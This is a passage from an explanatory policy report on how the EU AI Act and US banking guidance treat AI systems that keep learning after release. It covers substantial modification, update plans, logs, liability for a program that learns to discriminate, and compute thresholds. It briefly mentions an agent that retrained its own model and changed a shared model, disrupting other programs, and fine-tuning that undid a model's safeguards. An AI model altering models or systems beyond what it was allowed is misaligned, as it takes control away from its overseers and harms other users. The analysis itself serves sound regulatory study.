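substantial = not planned in the first assessment AND (affects compliance with the requirements OR changes the intended purpose)

Whether a change is a substantial modification doesn't depend on its size or on whether it affects the weights, so a new system prompt could qualify and retraining the whole network might not.

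After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current deployer will keep using it. Under *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, the changed system should count as a new one. The provider may not have to repeat every test, though. The Act's concept of substantial modification draws on the EU's general guide to product rules, which lets a manufacturer skip tests of anything the change did not affect.

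CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition to a retailer that buys a program for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. The table lists the arguments about five changes.

| Change | For a new assessment | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the program to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos | The purpose, the data and the functions all change | Little, unless the provider planned for this |
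| The retailer uses it for every advertised job | It affects more people, in jobs the assessment did not cover | The purpose is still recruitment |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between groups of applicants | The data are of the same kind |
| The retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist | The risks may change | It uses a setting the vendor supplied, and the model stays the same |
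| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Accuracy may change significantly | The vendor may have planned the replacement |

CERRE considers only the first change likely to be a substantial modification. The fourth change shows that the definition depends little on training, since lowering the cut-off might affect applicants more than training on a month of new data.

### Updates planned at the first assessment

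Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation (Springlex, 2024). CERRE includes learning from users' reactions in this exception, as long as the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

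Suppose the hiring program's provider plans to retrain it every month. The plan allows accuracy for any age group to fall no more than two percentage points below that of the assessed version.

| | Assessed version | May's candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants under 50 | 82% | 85% | +3 points |
| Applicants aged 50 and over | 80% | 77% | −3 points |

If most applicants are under 50, the candidate version is more accurate overall, but it breaks the plan. The provider can reject it and keep April's version. If the provider releases it anyway, the exception doesn't apply, and the provider would probably have to assess the system again because the update makes it less accurate for a particular group.

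The limits are measured against the assessed version, which prevents the slow decline that the furniture shop's nightly comparisons missed. But an update outside the plan can be too small to count as a substantial modification on its own. CERRE therefore suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, consider periodic reviews of whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. It warns that the reviews would add to companies' costs. One review a year seems a modest expense for a program retrained monthly.

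Providers have an incentive to write broad plans, because a change the plan covers does not need a new assessment. But a plan to "improve the model through regular retraining" hardly pre-determines anything, because it sets no limits that a release could break. If no outside body reads the plan, its vagueness might go unnoticed until a national authority investigates.

Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first program's provider retrains it under an approved plan, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program, which its own provider tested with the old scores, may now warn staff too late, yet neither provider has made a substantial modification. Irregular's agent caused a similar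 problem by changing a model that several programs shared, although in that case one team could have tested all of them.

The exception is also hard to apply to training that depends on releases. If a hiring program learned from live users, as Composer did, each release would be both a test and an update to a live system. According to CERRE, the Act's exemption for research before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Separate rules allow such tests for high-risk systems but require a written plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Meeting those requirements every five hours would be hard, so the provider would have to include the whole loop in its first assessment.

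### Logs and feedback loops

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the same article, adds that the logs must, among other things, help people identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification and support the provider's monitoring of the system after release.

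For a system that keeps learning, this should mean logging each update as well as each decision. If the hiring program's log showed only that it had ranked an applicant 40th, nobody could tell whether a planned or an unplanned version had produced the ranking. Recording the digest of the weights beside each ranking would solve this, although the logging provisions do not mention digests.

If a high-risk system keeps learning, the European Commission's *Article 15* also requires its provider to design it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The hiring program could easily create such a loop. Suppose the retailer interviews the 20 highest-ranked of 200 applicants, and the program later learns from which of them did well in the job. It gets no evidence about the other 180. If it wrongly ranked older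 applicants low, few of them would be interviewed, and the next version would have few examples showing that the ranking was wrong.

The provider could also ask the retailer to interview five randomly chosen applicants from the other 180, and could give their results more weight in training. Analysts in Akhtyamov's simulated bank similarly checked 5% of cleared customers, but that was too few to reveal most of the missed flags. The retailer would therefore need results from many vacancies to learn much from five extra interviews at a time.

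The same article requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how the systems behave by exploiting weaknesses. A provider that trains on strangers' input, as the furniture shop does, would have to consider that applicants might try to teach the program to favour them.

If monitoring reveals a fault, the provider must correct it. The Act defines a recall as taking a system out of service, disabling it or having it returned. None of these is a rollback, so a provider that wants to restore an earlier checkpoint should put that in its plan. The version it originally assessed is the easiest to justify restoring, provided the data and connected programs haven't changed much since.

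### When the user becomes the provider

The retailer bought its hiring program, so the vendor is the provider. If the retailer substantially modifies the program and it remains high-risk, the retailer becomes the provider under the European Commission's *Article 25*. It then takes on a provider's duties, including the new conformity assessment, and the vendor stops being the provider of that system. The retailer would also become the provider if it put its own name on the program, or if it changed a system that was not high-risk so that it became high-risk.

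The vendor still has to help. Since the July 2026 amendments, the article has specified that this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation detailed enough to assess compliance;
- known limitations and ways in which the system fails;
- access for testing and validation.

A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer could then be responsible for a model whose weaknesses the vendor knows but need not disclose. CERRE notes that another paragraph requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what help they will give. According to CERRE, it's unclear whether a vendor's ban also removes this second duty. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. On its face, a lender that built a credit agent on Kimi K2.5 would therefore need a written agreement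 with Moonshot, which someone who simply downloads the weights doesn't have.

According to CERRE, the modifier doesn't appear to have a direct duty to tell the original vendor about the change. The vendor may keep answering customers' questions about a system that no longer behaves as it did when the vendor tested it.

Agents make it harder to say who modified a system. If an agent enters a high-risk area by itself, for example by ranking job applicants while organising an office's email, CERRE finds that the Act doesn't settle whether the vendor or the company using the agent should answer for this. The same uncertainty applies to an agent that retrains its own model, as Irregular's did. The company that gave the agent permission to train and deploy seems more responsible, because it could have withheld either permission.

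### Dates and missing guidance

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It blames delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that companies need for compliance. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates:

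| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems with a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. The think tank CERRE wants them to include lists of changes that do and do not qualify, like the existing lists for medical software, and to leave routine updates outside the rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from this, were among the companies that gave support or input to CERRE's series. Still, the lists would help small companies most, because they are less able to pay for legal advice on every update.

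### One third of the original training compute

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Kimi K2.5, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of these models must document them, among other duties. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model. This happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indicator, the guidelines use whether the modification takes more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

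Take a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The line is 10²⁵. A nightly update that used 10²⁰ operations would need

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 nights,

or about 274 years, to reach it. This isn't an unusually small update. By a common estimate of six operations per weight for each token, it would be enough to train a model with a trillion weights on about 17 million tokens, or 17,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens.

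That calculation adds the updates together, but it is unclear whether the guidelines do. Their indicator is based on the compute used for a modification, which could mean one night's training or all training since the original release. The difference has no practical effect for the shop, but it could for a vendor that updates every five hours. If each of the vendor's 1,750 updates a year used 6 × 10²¹ operations, none would come near the line alone, but together they would cross it within the year. Adding them up seems the better reading, because the final weights contain the effects of every update, and a company could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting one large training run into many small ones.

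A single round of further training can also exceed the one-third threshold. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into its base. If so, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot had, which is nine times the threshold. If the Commission counted compute in the same way, Cursor would probably be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU and responsible for documenting it.

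Compute is a poor guide to changes in safety. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards and cost less than $0.20. The guidelines' broader test might still cover such a change, since it refers to systemic risk, but anyone who relied on the compute indicator would not check whether it did.

When a modification falls below the threshold, there may be no one who has to update the model's documentation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for small modifications. After a year of nightly adapters, the published documentation could no longer accurately describe the model the shop's customers are talking to.

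Wilf-Townsend (2025) describes a more general problem in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models deserve attention, but a model that learns in use can gain abilities after that compute has been counted. If each user's copy learns separately, there may be as many models as users.

### The insurance agent whose program learned to discriminate

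Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, gives an example with three parties. A developer trains a general model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company retrains it for the insurance industry. An insurance salesperson then uses the product for some time, and it learns from that use to discriminate illegally against clients, which the salesperson didn't intend.

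Each party has an argument against being held responsible. The developer's model did not discriminate when the developer released it. The software company may not have seen what its product learned in one customer's office. The insurance agent caused the change but probably knows least about how to detect or prevent it. Wilf-Townsend's main point is that AI companies today understand their models best and also control them, whereas learning in use gives some of that control to people who understand the models much less. He finds a strong case for holding users responsible if they deliberately train a model to break the law, but leaves open who is responsible when this happens by accident. He considers closer monitoring of individual copies, which could invade users' privacy, and rules on how developers let their models change.

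The AI Act partly settles who is responsible if the product prices life or health insurance, a use the Act lists as high-risk. The software company is then the provider. The insurance agent would take over that role only by making a substantial modification, and it's doubtful that ordinary use of a product designed to learn counts as one. The company chose how the product learns, and its design had to address feedback loops and set limits on planned changes. But the company owes these duties to regulators, and they do not settle who compensates a client who was refused a policy.

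In a 2026 essay in Mint, an Indian newspaper, a partner at the law firm Trilegal proposes a simpler rule based on electricity supply, where the power company answers for everything up to the meter and the household for the wiring and appliances beyond it. Under the proposal, a developer would have to build safeguards that survive later training, and its liability would then end when it supplied the model. Those who deploy a model that learns would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken.

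This rule would spare the refused client from having to prove that anyone had been careless, and it would make businesses think harder before choosing a product that learns. But the developer's protection depends on a condition that few could meet now, given how easily harmless training weakened refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

The comparison with electricity also fails when there are three parties, because the essay doesn't say which side of the meter the software company is on. If the insurance agent is strictly liable, the liability falls on the person least able to detect the fault. Suppose the program refuses 25 of the agent's 250 clients from one ethnic group and 35 of 250 from another. Even if it treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six, so the agent could honestly see no pattern.

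The software company can run a better test by sending each customer's copy the same invented applications, in pairs that differ only in signs of the applicant's race, and comparing the answers. Combining real decisions from many customers would work less well, since each copy has learned something different. The company can also run the test before every update takes effect and block the updates that fail.

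It therefore seems fairest to make the software company liable to the client first. It could then recover some of the money from an insurance agent who had ignored a warning or switched off the test, or from a developer that had hidden a known weakness. Small software companies might have to buy insurance or stop offering products that learn, and some useful products would disappear. That loss is easier to accept in insurance and hiring, where a wrong answer can deny someone cover or a job, than in a program that learns a person's preferred date format.

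### American banks: guidance that leaves agents out

US banking regulators have long expected banks to test and monitor the models they rely on. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their previous guidance on this. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, contains much that would suit a learning agent. Banks should validate a model, generally before its first use, and decide how often to repeat the validation partly by how often the model changes. People with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model. If a bank customises a vendor's model, it should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

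But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Other AI models remain in scope, so a bank that retrains a conventional credit-scoring model every month can follow the guidance. If the bank replaces that model with a language-model agent that learns every night, the guidance no longer applies, even though the agent is harder to test and its behaviour can change in more ways.

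The difference is smaller in practice than on paper, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to work out the rules for agents themselves.

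A lender operating in both the EU and the United States would face quite different requirements for the same agent. In the EU, an agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever technology it uses, and from December 2027 its provider will need a conformity assessment and, if the agent keeps learning, a plan for its updates. In the United States, general laws such as those against lending discrimination still apply, but the lender decides whether a nightly weight update needs a test or an approver. The lender could use the European plan in both places, or freeze the weights as Akhtyamov proposes.
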